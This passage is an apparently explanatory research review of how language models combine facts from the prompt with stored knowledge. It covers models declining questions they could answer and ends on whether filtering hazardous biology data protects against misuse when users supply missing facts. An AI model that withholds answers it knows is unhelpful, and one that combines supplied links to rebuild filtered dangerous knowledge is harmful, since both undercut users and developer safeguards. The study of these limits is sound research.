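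None of these experiments cleanly separates supplying the first hop in the prompt from supplying the second. RippleEdits tests both but allows copying in one of them, Singh's scores combine them, and Banerjee and colleagues tested only the second. It is therefore too strong to claim that supplying either fact is enough. GPT-3 answered most questions when given the first hop, at least when the prompt contained nothing else. Supplying the second hop was enough for GPT-4.1 in documents of up to 100,000 characters, but other models often failed to connect it to the fact stored in their weights.

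A small change to RippleEdits would give a better comparison. The prompt could name a new employer for each of eleven real people, choosing real companies the model knows. One question could ask who founded the company where one of them works, which puts the new fact in the first hop. Another could describe the person by a stored fact, such as a book she wrote, and ask for her employer, which puts the new fact in the second hop. A model that copied a company at random from the prompt would answer the second question correctly about 9% of the time, so a score well above that would show that it had recalled who wrote the book.

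## Checking whether the model ignores what it already knows

A model can have a fact stored in its weights, read the prompt fact correctly, and still not answer because it restricts itself to the prompt. Asked who created Kevin's favorite programming language, it might reply that the text mentions Python but doesn't name its creator, even though it would answer Guido van Rossum if asked directly who created Python. We can call this failure "suppression". It can lower a score only when the prompt contains relevant text and the question also requires a fact from the weights, so it particularly affects the mixed condition. In a 2024 test, GPT-4o declined to answer 60% of such questions, but only 27% when told that the text was insufficient.

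### The EchoQA test

Cheng and colleagues built that test, called EchoQA, to see whether six models would use their stored facts when the prompt supplied other information. They first asked each model multiple-choice questions about single facts, such as what cats prey on, and always offered "unknown" as an option. They kept only the facts that the model answered correctly, so each model had its own set of questions.

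They then added a complementary fact, meaning one that the model didn't know and that the question also required. They did this differently for each of their four source datasets:

- **Biology.** The dataset contains invented organisms, such as a bat called *Myotis lucifralis* that shares its roosts with a real one, *Myotis nattereri*. The prompt gives the roosting partner, and the question is what that partner eats.
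- **Facts about people and works.** A template links a real person to an invented one. The prompt states that Eleanor Davis frequently collaborates with "PersonA", and the question is what the collaborator's occupation is (cartoonist and illustrator).
- **Existing multi-hop questions.** Cheng and colleagues kept questions for which the model knew some of the facts but not others, and supplied the paragraphs for the ones it didn't know.
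- **Commonsense.** Llama 3.1 70B wrote new facts and questions around things the model already knew.

The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer, so EchoQA doesn't measure latent composition. This makes the failures more surprising, because a model that has just written "*Myotis nattereri*" only has to recall what that bat eats.

The standard prompt already asked the models to combine the information with their own knowledge. A stronger version added that the information was not enough and that the model should use its own knowledge to answer. The table shows how often each model chose "unknown" on the biology questions.

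| Model | No information | Complementary fact | Complementary fact, and told it is insufficient | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 66% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 60% | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 76% | 68% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 63% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 59% | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 40% | 81% | 74% | 29% |

Five of the six models chose "unknown" more often when they were given one of the facts they needed, even though this should make a question easier. Only o1-preview, an early reasoning model, chose it less often.

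The first column is a poor baseline, though, because the models could guess from the names and the answer options. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B mistook *Myotis lucifralis* for *Myotis lucifugus*, the little brown bat. It reasoned that bats eat insects and correctly chose the only insects on the list, a family of moths. When the prompt named the roosting partner, the model wrote that it had no exact information about that bat's prey and chose "unknown". The high rate for o1-preview with no information may therefore show only that it was less likely to guess about an unfamiliar organism.

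Comparing the other three columns avoids this problem. GPT-4o declined 60% of the questions when given the complementary fact and 8% when given all the facts, a difference of 52 percentage points. Telling it that the information was insufficient removed 33 of those points, or nearly two thirds. The share was 62% for Llama 3.1 70B and 42% for o1-preview, but only 12% for GPT-4o-mini and 15% for Qwen 2 7B. For the last two, either the instruction was too weak or suppression was not the main problem.

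Cheng and colleagues also read 200 cases where Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly when given no information but failed when given the complementary fact. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options, and even wrote that it lacked information. The sample illustrates what suppression looks like but can't show how common it is, and some of the earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

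Some of the "unknown" answers were also reasonable. A model that guesses between "fish" and "tiger" passes the single-fact check half the time, so the test includes facts the model didn't know. Some biology questions need more than two facts, such as one about a species that the invented bat roosts with "through three intermediate species". Another asks what type of flowers an organism visits, but the answer key gives Sitka spruce, a conifer, and marks chickweed wrong.

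### When the text is irrelevant

A simpler part of EchoQA gives stronger evidence of suppression. Cheng and colleagues asked the model single-fact questions it had already answered correctly, such as who wrote a particular book, but added passages about other authors to the prompt. The model didn't need to combine any facts and only had to ignore the passages.

GPT-4o still chose "unknown" 50% of the time. Encouraging it to use its own knowledge reduced this to 13%, and making it write down what it knew before answering reduced it to 0.5%. With that last instruction, all six models were below 5%. Even with the standard prompt, o1-preview chose "unknown" only 6% of the time.

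Cheng and colleagues found that models disregard a known answer in over 60% of cases involving scientific knowledge. Models used commonsense facts much more easily, with nearly double the accuracy on complementary questions, perhaps because, as Cheng and colleagues suggest, such facts appear more often in training text. Later work sometimes overstates these results. For example, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites EchoQA as showing a rate above 60% in every domain, whether or not the text is relevant.

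### Removing a document the model could do without

EchoQA adds a fact that the model lacks. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) instead removed a document containing a fact that the model sometimes knew. Their questions had two to four hops and came with up to 20 documents, one supporting each hop and the rest distractors. They removed the document for the first hop and asked the first-hop question separately, without any documents, to see whether the model knew the answer.

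If it did, a two-hop question was now in the mixed condition, with the first hop in the weights and the second in the prompt. The table shows how removing the document changed Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy.

| Prompt style | Model knows the removed fact | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No | 26.0% → 20.8% | 28.6% → 29.1% | 29.7% → 28.8% |
| Answer only | Yes | 33.6% → 33.3% | 30.8% → 29.0% | 22.8% → 22.8% |
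| Chain of thought | No | 40.3% → 14.8% | 38.5% → 27.1% | 24.3% → 24.3% |
| Chain of thought | Yes | 40.2% → 30.0% | 30.8% → 39.7% | 20.7% → 23.9% |
| Answer after fine-tuning | No | 63.9% → 36.2% | 57.7% → 54.4% | 56.2% → 57.2% |
| Answer after fine-tuning | Yes | 57.5% → 52.2% | 40.7% → 41.6% | 54.3% → 54.3% |

The two-hop results with a chain of thought are the most informative. Removing the document lowered the model's score by about 25 points when the fact wasn't stored in its weights and 10 points when it was. If the two groups of questions were otherwise similar, having the fact in the weights made up for about 60% of the loss.

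It is hard to tell how much of the remaining 10 points is suppression, because the prompt told the model to answer "using only the provided search results", which meant leaving out its stored fact. Contrary to EchoQA, Huang and colleagues conclude that models fall back on stored facts even when told not to.

When the model had to answer immediately, removing the first document made almost no difference if the model already knew the fact in it, and lowered accuracy by only 5 points if it didn't. The model was apparently making little use of the first document in either case, so the first result doesn't show that it used the stored fact. The last document contains the answer, so a model can sometimes find it without completing the first hop. Qwen got 21% of these questions right when the first fact was in neither the prompt nor its weights.

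The results for longer questions are harder to interpret. Accuracy on three-hop questions with a chain of thought rose by 9 points after the removal, which suppression can't explain. The percentages are consistent with a group of 214 questions, so the rise is 19 extra correct answers. The four-hop group seems to have had only 92 questions.

Fine-tuning on about 20,000 similar questions made the difference between known and unknown facts clearer. The model then lost 28 points on two-hop questions when it didn't know the removed fact and 5 when it did. Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, showed a smaller difference without this training, losing 15 points when it didn't know the fact and 4 when it did.

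### Telling suppression from inability

A researcher who sees a low score in the mixed condition can find out whether suppression is responsible by asking about the same facts in several ways. With the Kevin example, the steps are:

1. **Ask for the stored fact alone, with no text.** If the model can't say who created Python, its failure on the two-hop question is a lack of knowledge.
2. **Ask for the stored fact again with the text in place.** The prompt now lists people's favorite languages, and the question is still who created Python. Nothing needs combining, so a model that passed the first step and fails here is suppressing the fact.
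3. **Repeat the two-hop question with an instruction to use outside knowledge.** For example, the researcher can add that the text may not contain everything the model needs. If accuracy rises, suppression probably caused at least some of the earlier failures.
4. **Write the stored fact in the prompt.** If the model still can't answer, its difficulty is in reading or joining the facts, whatever their source.

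If a model passes the second and fourth steps but fails the third, it can recall Python's creator with the text present, and it can join the two facts when both are written. It most likely fails the third step because it can't connect a fact in the prompt to a stored one, at least not in the time it has before answering. Letting it write a chain of thought would show whether time is the problem.

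The instruction in the third step must not ask the model to write down its stored knowledge before answering, because the test would then allow a chain of thought and no longer measure latent composition. EchoQA's most effective instruction did ask for this.

Wrong answers can also help identify suppression. A reply that the text doesn't say who created Python suggests suppression, while "Python" or the wrong person's name suggests that the model tried to combine the facts and failed. When GPT-NeoX failed with a new fact in its prompt, it mostly replied that the text didn't give the answer, so suppression may have lowered those scores too.

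Encouraging a model to use outside knowledge can also make it guess more. The test should therefore include some unanswerable questions, such as who created the favorite language of a person the text doesn't mention. If the model starts naming creators for these too, part of the improvement in the third step comes from guessing.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) contains 300 such questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025. One asks how much protection copper horse armor provides, when the documents available to the model list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Only "I don't know" or an equivalent answer counted as correct. Qwen3 32B instead answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item. Scoring only right and wrong names would miss this kind of error.

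### Evidence from newer models

Newer models don't always suppress stored knowledge. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 made no mistakes on Banerjee and colleagues' two chains, about brandade and cappuccino, in the shorter documents. However, none of the studies below repeats EchoQA's complementary questions with a current reasoning model.

Most recent studies look at text that contradicts a stored fact. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and ignore the passage in the prompt. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with what it knew. A plausible passage that contradicted its knowledge lowered accuracy to 33.7%, although the model explained its reasoning before choosing. An implausible one lowered it only to 71.8%. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not this pattern.

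*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found something similar without such an instruction. Four of the five models it tested followed a contradicting text at least 94% of the time, even when they had very high confidence in the stored fact.

These results show that text in the prompt still strongly influences recent models, but a model that accepts a plausible correction may be behaving sensibly. In the mixed condition, the text doesn't contradict the stored fact, so the model has no reason to give it up. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes questions that combine both situations. The model has to let a false premise in the prompt override one stored fact while still recalling another that the premise doesn't affect.

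*DeclineCraft* is the broadest recent test, covering 27 models, with reasoning both on and off where possible. Giving models five retrieved passages made them significantly more likely to decline to answer in 38 of 40 combinations of model and setting. For example, Llama 3.3 70B made up a number for the copper armor when it had no documents, but declined to answer when it had some. Declining was correct here, but the same tendency would be harmful if the model's weights contained the missing fact. Thakur and colleagues found that a prompt restricting models to the text made them decline many questions they could have answered.

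Without documents, turning on reasoning made 8 of 13 models less likely to admit ignorance, by 14 points on average, and made none more likely to. With documents, the effect varied from model to model, so o1-preview's much lower rates of "unknown" on EchoQA's irrelevant passages may not hold for every reasoning model.

### Training a model to use both sources

Cheng and colleagues suspected that suppression comes from training after pretraining, because models practice answering from a text and answering from memory but rarely see questions that need both. EchoQA's lead author and others later tested the effect of such training in small models in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer questions about invented people, some from memory and others from a text. The model then correctly answered only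 24% to 35% of the questions that needed both, even with a chain of thought.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, nearly doubled these scores after training on 12,800 combined questions. This supports the view that lack of practice is part of the problem. However, on the questions the model missed both before and after training, 86% of its first mistakes before training came at a step that needed the text. If the model had been suppressing its memory, most of those mistakes should have come at steps that needed recall.

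*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a model rely on facts it already knew when the retrieved text was wrong. On questions the model could answer without any text, this improved accuracy by an average of about 23% over ordinary reinforcement learning with retrieved text. Training therefore seems able to at least partly reduce a model's tendency to ignore what it already knows.

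### Reading the score as a lower bound

If a model can suppress what it knows, its success rate in the mixed condition is a lower bound on how often it can combine the two facts. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o declined 60% of EchoQA's biology questions, so it could have answered at most 40% correctly. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised that maximum to 73%, with no change to the model or the facts it had. Another wording might raise it further.

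The score is a lower bound only after corrections for guessing and shortcuts. Guessing alone would give 25%, since there are four possible answers besides "unknown". Shortcuts probably helped Qwen answer questions that were missing the first fact.

A researcher should report the exact wording of each prompt and give scores for both a neutral instruction and the best of several instructions meant to encourage recall. Keeping the highest score from many wordings would tend to inflate the result by chance, so the researcher should choose the wording on one set of questions and measure the score on another. A prompt that restricts the model to the supplied text tests something different, because a model that obeys it can't answer a question that also requires a stored fact.

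## Explaining why a written fact is easier to use

When the prompt supplies one of the two facts, the model only has to recall the other. Large models recall single facts reliably, but they often fail when they have to use the result of one recall to make another within the same forward pass. The second recall has to happen in later layers, which may not store the fact or may not be able to use the bridge entity in the form that earlier layers produce. Most of the evidence comes from questions where both facts are in the weights or both are in the prompt, so this explanation of the mixed case is partly inference.

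### The steps in each arrangement

Suppose a model has to say who created the programming language Django is written in, and both facts are stored in its weights. In the early layers, it recalls that the language is Python. Attention carries this result to the end of the question, where the later layers have to recall Python's creator. The word "Python" never appears in the text, so the model can't start processing it at the first layer.

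If the prompt states that Kevin's favorite language is Python, the word "Python" enters at the first layer, just as it did in pretraining. The model may recall Python's creator while processing that word and move the result to the end of the question in later layers, or it may copy "Python" to the end of the question and recall the creator there in the remaining layers. Researchers could test this by blocking attention from the end of the question to "Python" in the early layers, which should reduce accuracy only slightly in the first case but a lot in the second.

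If the prompt gives the second hop, such as a timetable entry with the room for the Python course, the model first has to recall Python from "Django". A later attention head then has to match the recalled Python to the word in the timetable and copy the room number.

| Where the facts are | What experiments have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Both stored | The model often recalls the bridge entity in earlier layers and reaches the answer in later ones | Why the second recall fails in large models |
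| First hop in the prompt | The model can recall a fact about an entity that the text names | Whether it does so when it reads the name or after copying it to the question |
| Second hop in the prompt | The model can recall the bridge entity in its early layers | That a later attention head matches the recalled entity to the right sentence |
| Both in the prompt | A small model makes each hop in one attention layer | That large models use the same method |

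### Lookups that come too late

Biran and colleagues examined the activations of six models as they completed phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon, and the answer is Yoko Ono. To test whether a model had recalled the bridge entity by a given layer, they copied activations from that layer into the model's processing of a new prompt, which asked for a description of an entity. They counted the bridge entity as recalled if the model described John Lennon.

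The table shows how often each entity was readable in Llama 3 8B, and the average layer at which it first became readable. All the wrong answers are to questions for which the model had learned both facts.

| | When the model answered correctly | When it answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, at the end of "the performer of Imagine" | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 |
| Answer, at the last word of the phrase | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |

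The bridge entity was readable equally often in both groups, but appeared three layers later when the model failed. Biran and colleagues suggest that by then, the remaining layers may no longer hold the knowledge needed for the second hop.

However, lateness doesn't explain the failures in every model. The bridge entity also appeared later in the failures of Llama 3 70B, Pythia 12B and, very slightly, Llama 2 7B. But it appeared slightly earlier in the failures of Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

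Their second experiment, called back-patching, tested the explanation more directly. They copied the internal numbers from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then ran the model from there so that it could use its earlier layers again. For between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position, at least one back-patch produced the correct answer.

These percentages show what is possible with the best choice of layers for each question. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a question counted as corrected if any one pair worked. Some corrections could therefore be luck, especially when the answer is a common one, such as a large country. Back-patching also gives the model more layers to compute with, so we can't tell from these results whether the later layers lacked the knowledge or too few layers remained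 to use it. Either problem would be smaller if "Python" were already in the prompt.

### Upper layers that only pass the answer on

A small model can show why later layers might lack a fact that the model knows. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities. The model learned every fact individually. Two-hop training questions also included 95% of the facts, which we call "practiced", but none of the other 5%.

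The standard model could use an unpracticed fact as the first hop, but not as the second. The last column gives results for a "looped" version, whose upper four layers have the same weights as its lower four.

| First hop | Second hop | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | 100% | 100% |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | Almost 0% | 97% |
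| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Almost 0% | 84% |

The looped figures come from the paper's main comparison. Elsewhere, the paper reports about 80% for an unpracticed first hop and 60% for two unpracticed facts. The difference may come from model size, since looped models with more layers did better.

An unpracticed fact works as the first hop because it produces the bridge entity in a familiar form. Zhang and colleagues replaced the internal numbers for the bridge entity in a two-hop question with numbers for the same entity from an unrelated single fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer usually stayed correct, and accuracy on new two-hop questions rose at about the same time. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that this depends on practiced facts that anchor the form of the bridge entity. Without them, models could not use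 an unpracticed first hop either.

The second hop fails for a different reason. When the small model answers a single question such as "Python, creator", its lower layers retrieve van Rossum, and its upper layers only turn that result into an output. Learning the fact this way never stores it in the upper layers. In a two-hop question, the model doesn't identify Python until layer 5, so it would have to retrieve the creator in those upper layers.

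Zhang and colleagues support this account in three ways:

- **Linear probes.** For single questions, a simple linear formula could predict the model's final internal numbers almost perfectly from those at layer 5. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had work to do.
- **Blocked attention.** For single questions, hiding the entity from the upper three layers hardly mattered, but hiding it from the lower layers greatly reduced accuracy. For two-hop questions, hiding the bridge entity from the upper three layers reduced accuracy almost to zero.
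- **Retraining.** They trained the upper layers on the unpracticed facts, using internal numbers as input instead of words. The model then became much better at using those facts as second hops, although it had still never seen them in a two-hop question.

The retraining is the strongest evidence because it fixes the failure by adding only what is missing according to the explanation. A linear relationship between layers is weaker evidence because it could have other causes.

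*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) had already proposed much of this explanation. It found that a small model stores every fact in its lower layers, and a second copy in its upper layers only of those that appear as second hops in training.

### The cost of storing each fact twice

If a model needs two copies of each fact, it should need more parameters to answer two-hop questions. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose tested this prediction in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025). They trained models on profiles of 1,000 to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations to other people, such as a mother or a boss. They then compared each model's size with the amount of information it had learned.

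For N people and R relations, specifying one person takes log₂N bits, so the model has to store:

- **N × R × log₂N bits** if it stores each relation once and uses it for either hop.
- **2 × N × R × log₂N bits** if it stores each relation twice, once for each hop.
- **N × R × R × log₂N bits** if it memorizes the answer to every two-hop question.

With 1,000 people and 17 relations, the three methods require storing about 170,000, 340,000 and 2.9 million bits. Earlier research found that a model can store around 2 bits per parameter, so they would need about 85,000, 170,000 and 1.4 million parameters, not counting names and other details.

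Without a chain of thought, the results best fit the explanation that the models stored each fact twice, whereas with a chain of thought they fit a single stored copy. The models also failed on two-hop questions whenever a required fact had appeared in single-hop questions but never in the same position of a two-hop question.

The evidence for two copies is indirect. Johnston and colleagues measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single questions, so the expected limit is uncertain. They also tried to read the bridge entity from the models' internal numbers, but it was no easier to find in models that seemed to compose facts than in models that seemed to memorize answers.

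The capacity study's results also conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues on the first hop. In the capacity study, models couldn't use a fact as the first hop if it had never appeared in that position in training questions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, such facts worked more than 80% of the time. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues used a much larger model relative to the number of facts, and the ability appeared only late in training. In both studies, standard models failed when the second-hop fact had never appeared in that position in training questions.

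More parameters would not necessarily solve this, because they provide room for a second copy but don't make training reward storing one. Karmim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their biographies, attributing the failure to pretraining rather than a lack of capacity.

### A bridge entity in the wrong form

If the missing copy were the only problem, putting the second fact in later layers should solve it. Balesni and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with their invented couples. They taught the model who was married to whom by changing only the weights in layers 0 to 12, and where each spouse was born by changing only those in layers 12 to 24. Then they trained all the layers on two-hop questions, and repeated the sequence once.

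Without a chain of thought, the model still did no better than chance on new questions, and its loss on the correct answers improved only slightly. Balesni and colleagues point out that facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time. If order were the only obstacle, the model should have answered around 50% of the questions correctly even without this training.

Storage order did matter when Feng and colleagues taught OLMo the names of new mayors. The model could use these facts as second hops much better when they were stored in its last eight layers than in its first 24. The bridge entities were real cities such as Tokyo, while Balesni and colleagues used invented people such as Hay. So storing the second fact in later layers seems to help, but an unfamiliar bridge entity can still be an obstacle.

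Balesni and colleagues suspect that the obstacle is the form of the bridge entity, because the model learned "Hay" as an output in one fact and as an input in the other. Even if layers 12 to 24 hold her birth city, they learned to retrieve it after the early layers had processed the word "Hay", and may not retrieve it when those layers have only recalled her.

Zhang and colleagues measured a difference of this kind in their small model. They compared the internal numbers for a bridge entity the model had recalled, at layer 5, with those for the same entity when the model read it as a word, at layer 1. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one.

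A mismatch doesn't always prevent composition. The standard model answered more than 80% of the questions whose second hop it had practiced, even though its recalled entities looked nothing like words, because its upper layers had learned to use the recalled form directly. So the mismatch is a problem mainly for facts the model has only used with a written name.

Balesni and colleagues also tried training Llama to represent the bridge entity internally. They added a second training goal at layer 10, at the last word describing the bridge entity. One version rewarded the model for predicting the bridge entity's name from its internal numbers at that point. The other rewarded it for making those numbers resemble the ones that represent the name as an input.

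Neither version improved two-hop accuracy, but this is weak evidence against their hypothesis because the model learned to represent the bridge entity in the training questions, while its results on new questions were close to chance. In the second version, the cosine similarity was only about 0.2. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model would have completed the second hop if the bridge entity had been in the right form. Balesni and colleagues also note that the added goal rewarded the model for forming the bridge entity, but not for using it.

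### Sending the bridge entity back to the first layer

When the model writes "Python" in its chain of thought, the next forward pass processes it as an ordinary word, and the early layers already hold the fact about Python's creator. The model therefore doesn't need a second copy of that fact, and the mismatch in form disappears. It is then in nearly the same position as if someone had written Kevin's favorite language in the prompt.

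One difference is that the model has to recall the bridge entity correctly before writing it. If it writes "Ruby" by mistake, the next pass will look up the creator of Ruby. Gekhman and colleagues found that false intermediate facts in a model's reasoning consistently made its final answers less accurate. When the prompt supplies the first hop, the model doesn't have to recall it, though it can still misread it.

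The order of the fact and the question also differs. In a chain of thought, "Python" comes after the question, so the context already shows that the creator is needed when the model processes the word. In most prompts the fact comes first, and the model processes "Python" before the context shows whether the question is about its creator, its age or something else.

A looped model sends its internal numbers through the same layers again without first turning them into a word. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, this let the upper layers use facts that the lower ones had learned. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also trained looped models from scratch and found that they could combine stored facts that standard models could not. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that looping helps a model use its knowledge but does not increase how much it can store.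 We would expect this if the second pass reuses the first copy of each fact.

Looping does not always solve the problem of form. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped model gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 after its first pass, and the same layers held the fact it needed for the second hop. The model still composed facts imperfectly, particularly outside its training data. A written word avoids this difficulty because the model has used words as inputs throughout its training.

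### When both facts are in the prompt

Facts in the prompt don't need a copy in any particular layer, because attention can reach the prompt from every layer. The three-layer model that Guo and colleagues trained followed the same steps whatever symbols the prompt contained, so a model can learn once how to combine prompt facts and apply the method to any of them. However, the small-model experiments suggest that a model has to learn the second hop separately for each stored fact.

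Models don't learn the general method automatically, though. For roughly the first 400 training steps, the three-layer model learned only to pick one of the five possible answers at random. Its accuracy rose abruptly at around 800 steps, when it began to follow the chain.

Guo and colleagues found similar guessing in Llama 2 7B. Adding a single decoy chain to the prompt halved the model's probability of giving the correct answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one decoy each, it usually answered correctly with up to four decoys, so it had evidently learned something more general than choosing between two chains. This doesn't prove that it used the same layer-by-layer method as the small model.

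*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary pretraining may not be enough to teach this method. Its prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says that each of three others was born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model is asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Two-hop reasoning barely emerged even in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. But the three large models that Detkov and colleagues studied most closely scored at least 94% on chains of two or three facts in the prompt. So the advantage of written facts depends on whether the model has learned to follow a chain through text.

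This also matters when only the second hop is in the prompt. In the three-layer model, the bridge entity comes from the text, so the model matches one written symbol to another. In the mixed condition, the model has to match "Python" as recalled from its weights to "Python" as written in the prompt. If the two have different forms, the model could recall that Django uses Python and still fail to find the line about Python in the timetable.

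Researchers could check this by replacing the model's activations for the recalled entity with activations from a sentence that names Python. If accuracy rose even when the model had recalled Python correctly, the way the model represents a recalled entity would be part of the problem.

### From small models to large ones

The most complete explanations come from the smallest models. Zhang and colleagues studied a model with eight layers, and the largest model in the capacity study had 15 million parameters, about 500 times fewer than Llama 3 8B. Both studies used artificial facts in a few fixed formats. A large model is trained on text about Python in many contexts, including sentences that refer to it without naming it. This training could store facts about Python in the model's later layers that a small model would store only in its early layers.

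Some results from larger models follow the same pattern. Llama could combine an invented first hop with a natural second hop, which it had probably practiced in pretraining, but not two invented facts. However, an unpracticed second hop does not always fail in large models. OLMo could use the facts about the new mayors as second hops without having seen them in any two-hop statement.

Zhang and colleagues also tested looped models on natural-language questions built from Wikidata. These models answered 62% to 66% of the questions correctly when both facts were unpracticed, so looping helps with more than artificial symbols. But the researchers trained these models from scratch, so the result is weak evidence about how a large pretrained model stores its facts.

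*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that showing models similar to GPT-2 single facts in the position where the second hop would appear was not enough for them to compose those facts. Practice with a fact may therefore have to include using it with a recalled entity.

Most of the direct evidence from large pretrained models concerns timing. Biran and colleagues could correct more than half of the failures they studied in Llama 3 70B by returning information to earlier layers. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) trained a small set of added weights at different layers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tested the models on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions. Training at the earliest layers tested raised accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points, while training at late layers generally helped much less. MuSiQue questions normally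 come with paragraphs containing the facts, so the models may have become better at using the prompt rather than at recalling facts.

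## Judging how far removing one fact protects against misuse

Filtering a fact out of the training data can stop a model from recalling it, but the model may still be able to use it when someone supplies it. In one test, models trained without documents on a sensitive area of biology scored near chance on questions about it, but almost matched an unfiltered model when the relevant text was in the prompt. The protection therefore depends on how likely the missing fact is to appear in the prompt, and on whether the model can work it out from other things it knows.

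### Removing the conclusion or removing a link

Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to identify who created the language that Django uses. This is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous conclusion that follows from two facts. The developer could remove every document stating the conclusion, that Guido van Rossum created Django's language (a conclusion filter), or every document stating who created Python (a link filter).

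With a conclusion filter, the model still learns that Django uses Python and that van Rossum created Python. It may be unable to combine these facts without a chain of thought, but it probably can with one, as the models that Balesni and colleagues taught separate facts usually could. Failures of latent composition therefore offer little protection against a user who can ask the model to work step by step. They are more useful to a developer who can monitor the model's reasoning, because the bridge entity then appears in text the developer can check.

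With a link filter, the model can still name Python but can't recall its creator, however long it reasons. It can answer only by inferring the link from other knowledge or getting it from a user, a document or a search tool. Supplying the link puts the model in the mixed condition, where GPT-3 answered most two-hop questions correctly.

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) explain why removing a conclusion is often not enough. Their argument is about unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model after training, but it also applies to data filtering because, as they point out, no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never training on it.

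In the paper's example, a model identifies animals by their features. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. If the developer removes "tiger", a user can still get the model to reason about tigers by describing a big striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" or "striped", but the model needs both to recognize a zebra.

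The zebra example also shows the drawback of a link filter. A link that appears only in harmful chains can be removed with little loss, but many links in chemistry and biology are also part of harmless chains. A developer who wants the model to help with school chemistry has to leave those in.

Shumailov and colleagues call the return of removed knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning". In slightly simplified notation, their claim is

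**M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)**

M is the original model, and M′ is the model after material X is removed. With a suitable prompt, M′ should handle X about as well as M did. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how closely M′ matches M in practice.

### What the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for a data filter. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens formed a separate stage with more scientific text and practice questions.

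The filter targeted the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover biology that is harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge relevant to biological threats. The researchers used another language model to list 6,178 technical terms from papers that experts had labeled as on topic. They flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

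The "strong" filter removed all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Even using the classifier in both stages added less than 1% to the training compute.

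The list of terms caught about 98% of the target documents in the researchers' own checks, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were target documents. The list selected documents by topic, so it would have removed conclusions and links together whenever they appeared in the same kind of document. A link that also appears in ordinary biology texts could easily have remained.

The table shows what the models knew afterwards. A random guess would score 25% on each test.

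| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target biology, without seeing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

In the first row, the model saw all four options, which makes it easier to reject an implausible one. In the second, the researchers showed the model only the question and compared the probabilities it gave to the four answers. They had already excluded 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone.

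The filters removed 42% to 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on the multiple-choice test. When the model couldn't see the options, the weak filter removed 84% of the advantage and the strong filter removed all of it. The remaining multiple-choice advantage could come from facts the filters missed, or from clues in the options that the researchers failed to exclude.

The unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose. It scored only 18 points above chance on the multiple-choice test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 65%. The experiment shows that filtering can bring a weak model close to chance, but not how much knowledge a much stronger model would retain.

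### What returned when the text was in the prompt

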